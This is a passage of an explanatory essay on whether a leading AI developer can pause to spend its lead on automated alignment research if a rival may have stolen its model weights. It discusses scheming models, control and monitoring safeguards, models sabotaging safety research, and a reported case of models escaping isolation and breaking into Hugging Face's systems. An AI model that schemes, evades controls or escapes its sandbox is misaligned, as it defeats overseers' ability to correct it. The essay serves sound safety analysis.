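# Spending a lead on AI-assisted alignment research when a rival may hold the same model

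## What it means to spend a lead, and what a stolen copy changes

In the debate on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, "spending a lead", or "burning the lead", means that a developer ahead of its competitors holds back capability work for part of its lead time to do safety work. In most versions of the idea, the developer stops building more capable models for some months and uses its best existing models for research on making AI systems safe. It resumes capability work before its nearest competitor has caught up.

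Spending a lead depends on a rival being behind. But a trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the same model on other computers. If the rival did this unnoticed, the leader would pause, relying on a lead it no longer had, while the rival used the same model with less care.

### Weights, compute and the length of a lead

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. To produce the finished weights, a developer spends money on data, research and compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with models. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent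 per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. Both models are long out of date, but making a leading model still costs vastly more than running it for an hour, and someone who steals the weights pays only to run it.

A lead is the time the nearest rival would need, on its own, to match the leader's best model. People state it in months, but the amount of progress in a month varies with the pace of research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), measures the recent pace in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better methods. Improved algorithms have multiplied effective compute by about three each year, and the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by roughly fifteen a year, so a six-month lead at this pace corresponds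 to about four times as much effective compute (the square root of fifteen). If AI models speed up AI research, six months will bring more progress than that, and the leader will lose more ground for each month it stands still.

A developer cannot measure its lead directly. It has to estimate what a rival could build, based on the rival's released models, chips and staff, and on any intelligence a friendly government shares.

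### Why a developer would stop

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The worry behind it is takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AI systems permanently take control from people. Many researchers expect this risk to rise sharply around the handoff, the point at which people let AI systems run most further AI development, including safety work. Systems that are misaligned at the handoff would train their own successors, and people might no longer understand the work well enough to notice.

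A developer that pauses shortly before that point has models capable enough to do a large share of the research, and it can run many copies of them at once. The models may also still be weak enough for people to supervise. Alignment research done largely by AI models is called automated alignment research, and a developer that waits until its models are good at it gets more done in each month of pause than one that stops early. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes the version most relevant here. In Plan C, a responsible company with a lead of two to nine months spends it on misalignment work near the handoff, without a government or a treaty to hold its rivals back.

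In a small real example from November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, described the essay as covering steps that Anthropic had taken unilaterally. Smaller experiments continued during the delay, which is much shorter than the pauses considered in Plan C.

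### The plan as a chain of assumptions

For a pause of this kind to work, five things have to be true together:

1. The leader is ahead, in that no rival can yet run a model as capable as its best one.
2. The leader knows by how much, closely enough to set a date for going on.
3. It will in fact pause, although pausing costs revenue and may cost it staff and investors.
4. Its models do useful alignment work in the time available.
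5. It resumes early enough to reach the next decisive capability level before anyone else.

The usable pause is the longest time the leader can hold back and still satisfy the last condition. It is shorter than the lead. A company that is six months ahead and pauses for all six would be level with its rival when it resumed, with no time left to apply what it had learned to the next generation of models.

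Every link in this chain can fail even without a theft. The leader may misjudge its rivals, its board may refuse to stop, or its models may produce research that looks sound but is wrong. After a hidden theft, in which a rival copies the weights without the leader knowing, the leader can no longer safely assume it is ahead, because the rival runs the same model. The leader also no longer knows the size of the gap. Its estimate covers only what the rival could build on its own, so even an accurate estimate may be useless. If the rival keeps the copied model for internal research, it releases nothing that would prompt the leader to revise that estimate. A theft that the leader discovers does less damage here, since the leader can at least shorten the pause or ask its government for help.

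The theft does not make the leader less willing to pause. If anything, a leader that overestimates its lead will find it easier to stop. As long as the intruder only copies the models, they also remain as useful for alignment research as before. The leader has the same models, staff and compute, so it will learn as much in four months as it would have without the theft. It can still restart on the planned day, but that day may be too late because the leader chose it based on a lead it no longer had.

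*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a December 2026 essay by the blogger Harjas, argues that the theft of a "superhuman automated researcher" would leave the American companies "with no lead to burn on safety and alignment". That is true of the copied model, which both sides could then run. The leader may still have a head start towards the next model, depending on what the thief did not take.

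### What comes with the weights

As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a thief who has a model's weights can run the model, adapt it by further training and profit from it without doing any research of their own. Besides the weights, RAND listed only two requirements: enough compute to run the model, and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves.

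A stolen copy behaves like the original because its weights contain the results of the developer's training, including training to refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions honestly. Any flaws that training left are in the copy too, such as a concealed tendency to deceive its supervisors, and the rival may know less about them than the leader does. The rival can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

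Much of what keeps a powerful model in check is outside its weights. The developer uses filters, software that monitors the model's actions, and people who read the alerts. A thief who copies the weights has to rebuild these safeguards or run the model without them. Safeguards are part of what is usually called the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with making a model safe. A rival in a hurry has a reason to avoid that tax by leaving them out.

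The thief does not get the leader's compute, which matters a lot for research because it limits how many copies of the model can work at the same time and how many experiments they can run. The thief also does not get the leader's staff, who know why the model came out as it did. The stolen weights do not include anything the leader discovers later.

Stealing algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and using models, is different from stealing a model's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but the spy's employer could have improved every model it trained from then on, if it had the compute, data and engineers. Methods carry over from one generation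 of models to the next, so they stay useful for longer than weights, which can be used at once but soon become outdated. However, an expert can work out some of the methods from the weights.

Weights and methods are also kept in different places. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few well-guarded servers. Methods are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. In July 2026, according to Harjas, the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. The intruders reached the company's internal code, which likely contains algorithmic secrets, and made a harmless change request as proof. Getting terabytes of weights out unnoticed is a different task, so a rival may well have stolen one without the other.

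### Three rivals

How badly a pause misfires depends on which of three rivals the leader faces.

A trailing rival has no copy of the leader's model, so it must build its own and needs the full lead to catch up. Plan C was made for this situation. Such a rival may still borrow heavily from the leader through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six China-based AI firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is not theft of weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes operators who manipulated the model in conversation until it revealed its internal reasoning, which OpenAI normally withholds. They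 did not break encryption or enter a database. A firm that distils must still train its own model on the outputs it collects. Distillation shortens the lead, but the leader has some chance of detecting it in its own usage records and in the models the rival releases.

A rival that steals the model once gets the leader's best model as of the day of the theft. After that, the rival depends on its own compute, staff and methods, and it learns what the leader discovers during the pause only if the leader publishes it.

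A rival with continuing access to the leader's systems can take each new version of the weights as the leader makes it. A pause cannot restore the lead over this rival, because the rival can also take whatever the leader builds after resuming. Depending on which systems it has got into, the rival may also be able to read the leader's research, including alignment results it could use if it cared to.

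A leader that suspects an intrusion may be slow to learn which of these it is dealing with. Recent breaches at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, illustrate the delay. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that the company discovered one breach on 6 October and that intruders reached its development machines by another route on 24 October. Notion, a Fireworks customer, heard of an incident on 2 November and learned four days later that the intruders might have seen data belonging to Notion's own customers. Fireworks said it lost billing records, credentials, datasets and other AI-related data. The intruders were criminals, some of them known to be after money, and a state's intelligence service would presumably try harder to stay hidden.

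No theft of a leading model's full weights appears to have been publicly confirmed as of December 2026. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, referring to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks became known quickly because the files circulated openly. A rival that wanted a secret advantage would have no reason to circulate stolen files, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no hidden theft has occurred.

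### A six-month lead with a copy in it

Suppose a leader finishes a model that can do much of its alignment research and estimates that the nearest rival is six months behind. It decides to pause for four months and keep two in reserve. On the first day of the pause, a rival copies the weights and starts running them.

| Time | What the leader believes | What the rival is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The nearest rival needs six months to match the new model. Capability work stops. | It starts the same model on its own computers and sets it to capability research. |
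| End of month 4 | The rival is still two months short of the new model. Capability work resumes. | It has had four months of research with the new model's help. |
| End of month 6 | The rival matches the new model, and the leader is two months further on. | It has had six months of such research, against the leader's two. |

The leader was right that the rival would have needed those six months without the theft. But at the end of month four, the leader's error is larger than the two months it thinks it has left. It assumes the rival has yet to reach the new model, when the rival has been building on that model since the pause began. How far the rival has got by then depends on its compute and methods. A rival with few chips and no algorithmic secrets may have made little progress, and the leader may still reach the next level first, but a rival with plenty of both may already be ahead.

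The leader's alignment work in those four months taught it more about how to make its own model safe. The rival's copy dates from before that work began, so if the rival copied the weights only once, it has been running the model throughout with the faults that the leader paused to fix.

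## The case for spending the lead on automated alignment work

The people who have worked out Plan C in most detail would prefer a different plan, in which governments agree to slow AI development. If no agreement comes, they see a pause by one careful company as the best use of a lead. They argue that models close to the handoff can do much more alignment research in a month than people can, and that only a company at the frontier has such models early enough to use them for safety work before a rival uses similar ones for something else.

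The first advocates of having models do alignment research said little about leads, and the idea of pausing for that research came later.

### From a minimal product to a grace period

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made an early case in the 2022 essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Leike proposed that researchers need only build one system that is aligned and capable enough to do alignment research better than people do, rather than find a method for aligning AI systems of any strength. That system could then work on aligning its successors. People would still have to check its research, which Leike expected to be easier than producing it. The proposal depended on models becoming good at alignment research before they become too dangerous to use for it. The essay gave no figure for a developer's lead.

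OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023, with a new team called Superalignment led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on a great deal of compute to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then and gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

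Superalignment did not depend on a lead either. Its researchers were to work while colleagues kept building more capable models, so the programme would have used compute where Plan C uses time. Its end is still relevant to Plan C, because a fifth of the compute proved hard to defend inside a company that had other uses for it, and a company that pauses redirects far more.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of "nearcasts". In them he considered what people should do if transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived soon and in a world much like the present one. One of them, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, gives a figure for the lead. It describes an imaginary company called Magma, which expects to be able to build transformative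 AI within a year and has more than six months, but less than two years, before anyone else is likely to deploy it.

During that time, Magma may cause the disaster itself if it deploys its system too early, and a less careful company may cause it if Magma waits too long. Magma uses the months to train its systems, to test continually whether its attempts at alignment are working, and to look for weaknesses in its own set-up, with help from the AI systems where possible. These weaknesses include security holes that a misaligned system could exploit and ways a system could manipulate the staff. Karnofsky favoured closing such holes early, both to limit the damage and because a system that gets away with an exploit during training may earn a reward for it, which makes the same behaviour more likely.

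Magma's plan is recognisably a forerunner of Plan C, but it covers a wide range of possible lead times. A company that planned for a two-year lead and got six months would run out of time partway through its work.

### A range in which models are useful and still manageable

More capable models are also more dangerous, which is a reason not to wait for them before pausing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addressed this objection in the 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, which describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI models help build better AI models. In the safety loop, models help people make AI safer, and people can then trust models with more of that work. Carlsmith hopes the safety loop will either keep up with the capability loop or give people the means to restrain it.

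Safety work in this sense is broader than alignment research. It includes learning to build models that behave well, learning to assess how dangerous a given model is, and finding ways to hold back development when continuing is too dangerous. Models could help with all three, for instance by designing tests or developing technology to verify that other countries are keeping an agreement.

Carlsmith then describes a "sweet spot" of capability, in which models are good enough to speed up safety work radically but not yet able to overcome their safeguards and take control from people. A developer should try to stay in this range as long as it can and get as much safety work as possible out of its models while it is there. Some of that work raises the top of the range, since better safeguards let developers use stronger models safely.

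On this argument, when a company pauses matters as much as how long it pauses. If it pauses too early, its models add little to what its staff could do alone, and if it pauses too late, it cannot safely accept their help. Since the lead is limited, the company should spend it between those points, when each month yields the most alignment research.

The essay also discusses how this could go wrong. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. Models may sabotage the research, or hold back effort on safety while working well on everything else. They may become able to do great harm before they are of much use for safety, in which case the range does not exist. Even if it does, a company may pass through it too quickly. A lead helps with the shortage of time, because a company with no rival close behind can pause inside the range, but it does not help people check the research.

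### How much time each level of political will provides

How long a company can pause depends a good deal on who else is willing to help. In October 2025, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by level of political will into four plans and a fifth case in which hardly anyone makes an effort.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What happens in that time |
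|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years | Heavy investment in safety while capabilities grow slowly and under control |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for its companies | One to three years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and perhaps "janky" handoff |
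| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | The team uses limited compute to get research out of the models and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None to speak of | People try to build political will |

Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one researcher's judgements. The extra time cannot account for the whole difference, because a world whose governments can agree on a ten-year slowdown would presumably also guard its models better and have more people checking the results.

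Greenblatt concludes in the post that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, even though the gap between 7% and 75% might suggest that everyone should work for an international agreement. The conclusion comes from weighing the risk under each plan against the chance that the world ends up in it. Greenblatt gives the staff and leaders of AI companies a central part because the outcome under Plans C and D depends mainly on them. That is a large part of Plan C's appeal to people who work in the companies. Without any treaty or new law, one company's board could decide to carry it out.

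A company with a nine-month lead could pause for six months and still be three months ahead, while one with a two-month lead might have a few weeks for research before it had to consider ending the pause.

### Preparation, mitigation, pause and handoff

The most detailed version of Plan C comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that recommends Plan A. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the scenario's six authors wanted to slow research down, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. *AI 2040* states that whoever wins the present race is unlikely to have much of a lead, or to slow down unilaterally to reduce the danger.

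Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the six, nevertheless worked out what a company should do if it had a lead and was willing to spend it. Their alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040*, assumes a responsible leading company that competitors will overtake within one to twelve months. Its management will make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but leans towards carrying on and will accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve the company's chances of winning. Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as a very rough draft, and they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows it.

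The roadmap has four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun and lasts until models either make AI research labour at least three times as productive or can do virtually the whole job of a fairly senior research engineer as it stood in early 2025. Until then, models are too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety research. The company uses this time to develop methods it will need later.

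During mitigation, the company continues to scale up its models while using them for safety work. From this point it has to take seriously the possibility of scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own aims. The company therefore relies on control, a set of safeguards designed to hold even if the model is scheming, such as close monitoring and limits on what the model can access. At this stage, Greenblatt and Larsen most fear that models will secretly tamper with the training of their successors, so that later and much stronger systems inherit the wrong goals. Their next greatest fear is that models will sabotage the safety research, since the company might then hand over to systems that only look aligned. They worry less about an AI system escaping to outside computers, because most of the leader's advantage lies in the compute inside its own data centres.

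In this phase, the models run experiments on control, look for weaknesses in monitoring, help with security and build tests for later use. They also help to gain time, for instance by developing technology to verify international agreements or by demonstrating risks so that governments are more willing to act. Much of the company's effort goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to do the best work it can. Models tend to be worse at research whose results are hard to check, which includes a lot of alignment research.

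The pause begins when models reach a level that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, the minimum general capability at which a handoff could work. A Min-H model could automate both AI research and the continuing safety work after further alignment, elicitation and some narrow skill improvements. The main task of the pause is to align the model, which need not be aligned when the pause begins. Larsen gives an 80% range of 5 to 100 times for how much AI research would speed up at this level, but is "pretty uncertain" even of that range.

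In the fourth phase, the company hands off to the AI systems, which then also make strategic decisions and handle outside threats. Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to choose deliberately when to do this. But they expect real companies to scale past the important thresholds too quickly and then keep people formally in charge of work those people can no longer follow.

### What the leader does during the pause

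Scheming is the hardest problem in the pause because a scheming model would try to pass any test the researchers gave it. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore want to study substitutes. Researchers can catch a model that really schemes, perhaps after training designed to make scheming more likely, train a model to behave as a schemer might, or look for looser analogies. In one experiment with a looser analogy, a model expressed conservative political views only when it was confident that the user was conservative. Like scheming, this behaviour depends on who the model thinks it is dealing with. The researchers test remedies on these substitutes and hope that those that work will also work on real scheming.

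If the company becomes reasonably confident that its best model is not scheming, ordinary tests become informative again. The company can then test how the model would behave after a handoff, including on research that people find hard to judge. For example, researchers can ask the model to rediscover unpublished results that they know and it does not. They can train the model on some of the tests and hold out others to see whether the improvement carries over. Alignment is then closer to a normal engineering problem, with a measurable target and a known risk of overfitting to the tests.

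Anthropic has described a similar routine on its Alignment Science Blog. The developer audits a model using several methods at once. If it finds signs of misalignment, it quickly estimates the cause, rewinds the later stages of training as far as necessary and tries again with what it has learned. It repeats this until the model appears well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, it changes plans and tries to explain why the problem looks intractable.

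Advocates of Plan C think in months because each round of routines like these takes time for training, auditing and human judgement. A longer pause leaves room for more failed attempts. Greenblatt and Larsen treat the length as a trade-off that the company keeps revising. More time reduces the chance of scheming and makes a handoff more likely to succeed, but it also gives rivals longer to overtake. The company has reason to extend the pause if it sees signs that its models are scheming, and to shorten it if it learns of strong competing projects.

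### Why stop at the level that automates research

Greenblatt and Larsen would wait until Min-H because better models get more done in each month of a pause. If the company can pause for four months, it gets a year's worth of alignment research at the old pace if its models triple that pace, and more than three years' worth if they multiply it by ten. Researchers also learn more about dangerous models by studying models that are close to dangerous than by extrapolating from weaker ones.

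This only works if the company reaches Min-H safely. The roadmap relies on control to keep the danger low until then, although Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge some risk of losing control along the way. They think accepting some risk early lowers the total risk, because it gives the company more time to make the handoff safe.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect that at Min-H the pace of research will depend mainly on how quickly people can understand and check what the models produce. The company would then have little reason to go further, because it would have to hold smarter models back until its staff caught up, and those models would be harder to control. The roadmap uses "Max-C" for the highest level at which control still works without too great a burden, and tentatively places it above Min-H. In Carlsmith's terms, the range in which models are useful and manageable would run roughly from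 Min-H to Max-C. If Max-C turned out to be below Min-H, the company could not safely reach its intended stopping point.

Min-H is therefore a default with exceptions. A company should stop earlier if its control methods will fail before that point, and a company with an unusually long lead has time to pause both early and later. A company with poor security may do better with a different schedule. Scaling further can make sense for a company that has a trustworthy way to prevent scheming in stronger models but has not finished preparing for the handoff.

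A stolen copy would also be most valuable at Min-H. A rival that stole the model on the first day of the pause would have a system that could automate AI research with some further work. Stopping later makes the leader's months more productive, but also the rival's, to the extent that the rival has the compute to use them.

### Why some of the lead has to last beyond the handoff

In the roadmap, the pause uses most of the lead but not all of it, because the AI systems will still need some after the handoff. They have to build successors that are more aligned and more competent than themselves, and those successors have to do the same. A careful system will test each new generation before relying on it, and will sometimes reject the fastest method because it does not understand the result well enough. A rival's system that skips these steps will progress faster.

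The reserve gives the leader time to work carefully after it resumes, before its rival catches up. Suppose care makes the leader's progress a fifth slower than its rival's. The gap then closes by a fifth of a month every month, so a two-month lead lasts ten months and a one-month lead lasts five. If the leader resumes with no lead, the rival moves ahead at once, and the leader's aligned systems must either drop their precautions or fall behind, the same dilemma the company had tried to escape by pausing.

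The systems may also use the reserve to change the situation. Greenblatt and Larsen think the systems might outpace every competitor, reach a deal with them, or persuade governments to regulate them. They might also pass on an alignment method with low enough overhead for rivals to adopt. The roadmap also lists sabotage of competitors as a possible ending. Each takes time, and most are easier for the side that is ahead.

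The reserve is also the only part of the lead that can absorb a mistake about how long the lead was, which matters if a rival may have copied the model. In the roadmap, however, the reserve is meant to give the AI systems time to proceed safely, and a company that had set it aside for that purpose could not count on it to cover a theft as well.

### The last possible moment

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, brought Plan C to a wider audience in October 2026 with the essay *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is the view that people who think their AI company is doing something reckless should stop and tell the public why. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Alexander still supports a global pause and objects to people who campaign mainly or only for unilateral stops.

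Alexander wants to keep Plan C available in case better options fail. As the programmer Vitalik Buterin quotes the plan from the essay, the companies that care most about alignment build very powerful AI with as large a lead as they can, work on its safety, and release it "at the last possible moment" before their less careful competitors would beat them. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects that this amounts in practice to racing. In a later reply, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves second.

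The argument for staying in the race is that if the careful companies stop and the others do not, the first company to reach the handoff will be one that does not intend to pause there. The time that a careful leader might have spent on alignment is then lost, and the public has gained a warning that it may not act on.

RogerDearnaley illustrates this reasoning with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if a careful company develops advanced AI quickly, and about 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone is then worse than carrying on, though it could be better if it led others to stop. Even if a general stop were certain to end well, the chance of bringing one about would have to exceed 50% for stopping to be the better choice. That threshold falls as the two probabilities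 get closer, and at 65% and 60% it is one in eight. Whether Plan C beats a unilateral stop therefore depends on how much safer the careful company really is, which its own staff are badly placed to judge. The calculation leaves out pauses that end if nobody follows, which Irving (2026) defends against Alexander in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*.

Taken literally, "the last possible moment" also demands more than the roadmap does. It leaves no reserve for after the handoff, and a leader that overestimates its lead by a few weeks could act too late.

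### A small case from November 2026

The reasons others give for Plan C did not lead Anthropic to delay its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, the benefits of the technology and his belief that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He describes the company's strategy as setting an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, and denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

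Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The November essay proposes legislation to that end and lists steps Anthropic has taken without waiting for a law.

One of these steps is the six-week delay, which moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead and about an eighth of a twelve-month one.

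The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei suggests that legislation start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of these measures using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. It finds that the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks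 later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. All the figures are medians of wide distributions.

Delaying a training run by six weeks sets Anthropic back only a few days, because its staff and existing models keep finding better methods in the meantime. The later run starts from a better position and makes up most of the lost time. A two-week waiting period sets Anthropic back the full two weeks, because it slows the process by which models improve their successors. Capability researchers get each new model late, so the model they build with its help is late as well.

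The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities, but Plan C is mainly concerned with how much Anthropic's safety and security staff can do in six weeks, which the estimate doesn't cover. If the model is right, Anthropic gave up little of its lead, and those staff still gained six weeks before the training run. That is a good trade for Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that a company would accept the much larger sacrifice in Plan C, where most capability research stops for months. Archimedes, another commenter below StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the delay set Anthropic back at all, since the company might just have finished pretraining some models and have planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway.

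The 14-day wait is closer to Plan C than the delay is in one respect, because the new model already exists and the company keeps it away from capability research for a while. The rule, as Amodei describes it, doesn't prevent alignment researchers from using the model during those two weeks. A longer wait would give them a regular period with each new model before it began to help build the next one. Lifland welcomes the 14 days partly as practice.

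One of the two main purposes of Anthropic's six-week delay is also to improve the security around its model weights, a level of security that Plan C takes for granted. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap likewise puts the weights first among the things a company should secure.

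## The case for securing the weights before building the model

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is mainly about using a lead well, and security is one item in it. Another group of writers puts security first, arguing that a company cannot use its lead for alignment research if a rival can copy its model, so it has to protect the weights before it builds the model it means to use for that research.

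Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known early version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, treats the American lead over China as a military matter first, because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. He adds that every month of lead also matters for safety, because a developer with a healthy lead can use part of it for alignment work, while two developers racing neck and neck would have no time for caution.

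Theft would remove the lead. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that trillions of dollars of investment will count for nothing if China can steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets. He writes that the leading companies said they were building the most powerful weapon in American history, yet compared their security with that of "random tech startups". In The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company disagreed with many of his claims.

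According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that American safety efforts would be "mostly irrelevant" if someone else stole the weights of a model as capable as a person. He does not conclude that the companies should stop. The summary has him arguing that the United States must still win the race and predicting that its government will end up nationalising the research, partly to keep it secret.

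Karnofsky, who imagined a company called Magma to think through a short lead, gives security a more modest role, as one of four main ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The others are alignment research, standards with monitoring, and careful AI companies. Karnofsky calls these a playbook rather than a plan because partial success at any one of them helps even if people neglect the rest. Karnofsky also hopes that a careful company could get several months ahead and use its models for a huge amount of alignment research, and that hope depends on security.

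Karnofsky argues that even imperfect security against a state helps if it makes a theft take months. If a rival starts trying to steal the model on the first day of a four-month pause and needs three months to succeed, it has the model for one month of the pause instead of four. Good but imperfect security may also make it hard to steal the weights without being caught, and governments could threaten to retaliate.

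### From a break-in to a reason not to build

Harjas starts from nearly the same premises as Aschenbrenner and reaches the opposite advice. The essay, posted on the forum LessWrong on 6 December 2026, is a reply to companies that justify their haste by the need to stay ahead of China. Harjas argues as follows:

1. America needs a lead over China so that it can develop AI slowly and safely.
2. The leading companies are so insecure that start-ups have broken into them within hours.
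3. Hackers working for a state are more capable than a start-up, so they could easily steal the companies' secrets.
4. If they stole a superhuman automated researcher, America would lose its advantage just when the companies had planned to spend it on safety.
5. Until the companies can withstand a state, then, America should not let them push the frontier.

If the first four steps are right, a company that races to build such a model is working against its own stated purpose. The argument does not apply to a company that builds one for other reasons, such as to earn revenue or beat another American company.

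The last step is also advice to a country. If a single company followed it while its American competitors kept building, it would protect only its own model, and the thief could steal a similar one from a competitor. Harjas's conclusion therefore requires a government or an agreement among the companies, and Plan C was designed to work without either.

The third step is about secrets in general, but the fourth holds only if a thief can take a complete model. Harjas's main example, Hacktron's breach of OpenAI, helps show how different stealing a secret is from stealing a complete model.

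### What Hacktron reached

Hacktron's three researchers were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. The fullest account is 张 (Zhang)'s *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026.

On 23 July the researchers found a flaw in how Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public forum, handled image files. They asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 for vetted security specialists to write code that exploited it, and the first attempts failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. The next day Claude found a method that worked.

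The researchers could now enter the forum's server, where they collected login tokens. A login token is a string of characters that shows a service that someone has already signed in. To their surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. They used those employees' accounts to reach the company's main code repository. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they got from a first look to internal access in under 72 hours and took over the accounts of several employees, though Harjas counts two.

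The repository holds algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient. It does not hold the weights, according to people familiar with it. The researchers read some files and stopped when they realised the material might be sensitive. OpenAI says its own review found only limited reading of code changes and data about its private repositories. The company confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report, The Hacker News wrote, and later paid the team $6,500.

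So outsiders with little money reached some of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. Mohan Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technology officer, described the team as three ordinary people with Claude and Codex subscriptions. This is good evidence for Harjas's third step for methods, but much weaker evidence for weights, because an employee who can read code may not have permission to copy a model.

On the other hand, the researchers chose to stop, and nobody knows how much further they could have gone. An intelligence service would have carried on. It could have searched the code for clues about where the company keeps its weights and who can access them. The breach should raise the estimated chance that a state could steal a leading model, though we can't tell by how much.

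An incident about two weeks earlier, which involved no outside hacker, may bear more closely on the weights. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. So a company that builds a stronger model is also adding a possible intruder inside its own network.

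*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims more than any of these incidents supports. It judges that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has people or access inside them. If that includes access to the systems that hold the weights, the leader faces a rival with continuing access to its models. Access to only some staff accounts or offices would be a much smaller problem.

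### What security costs in lead time

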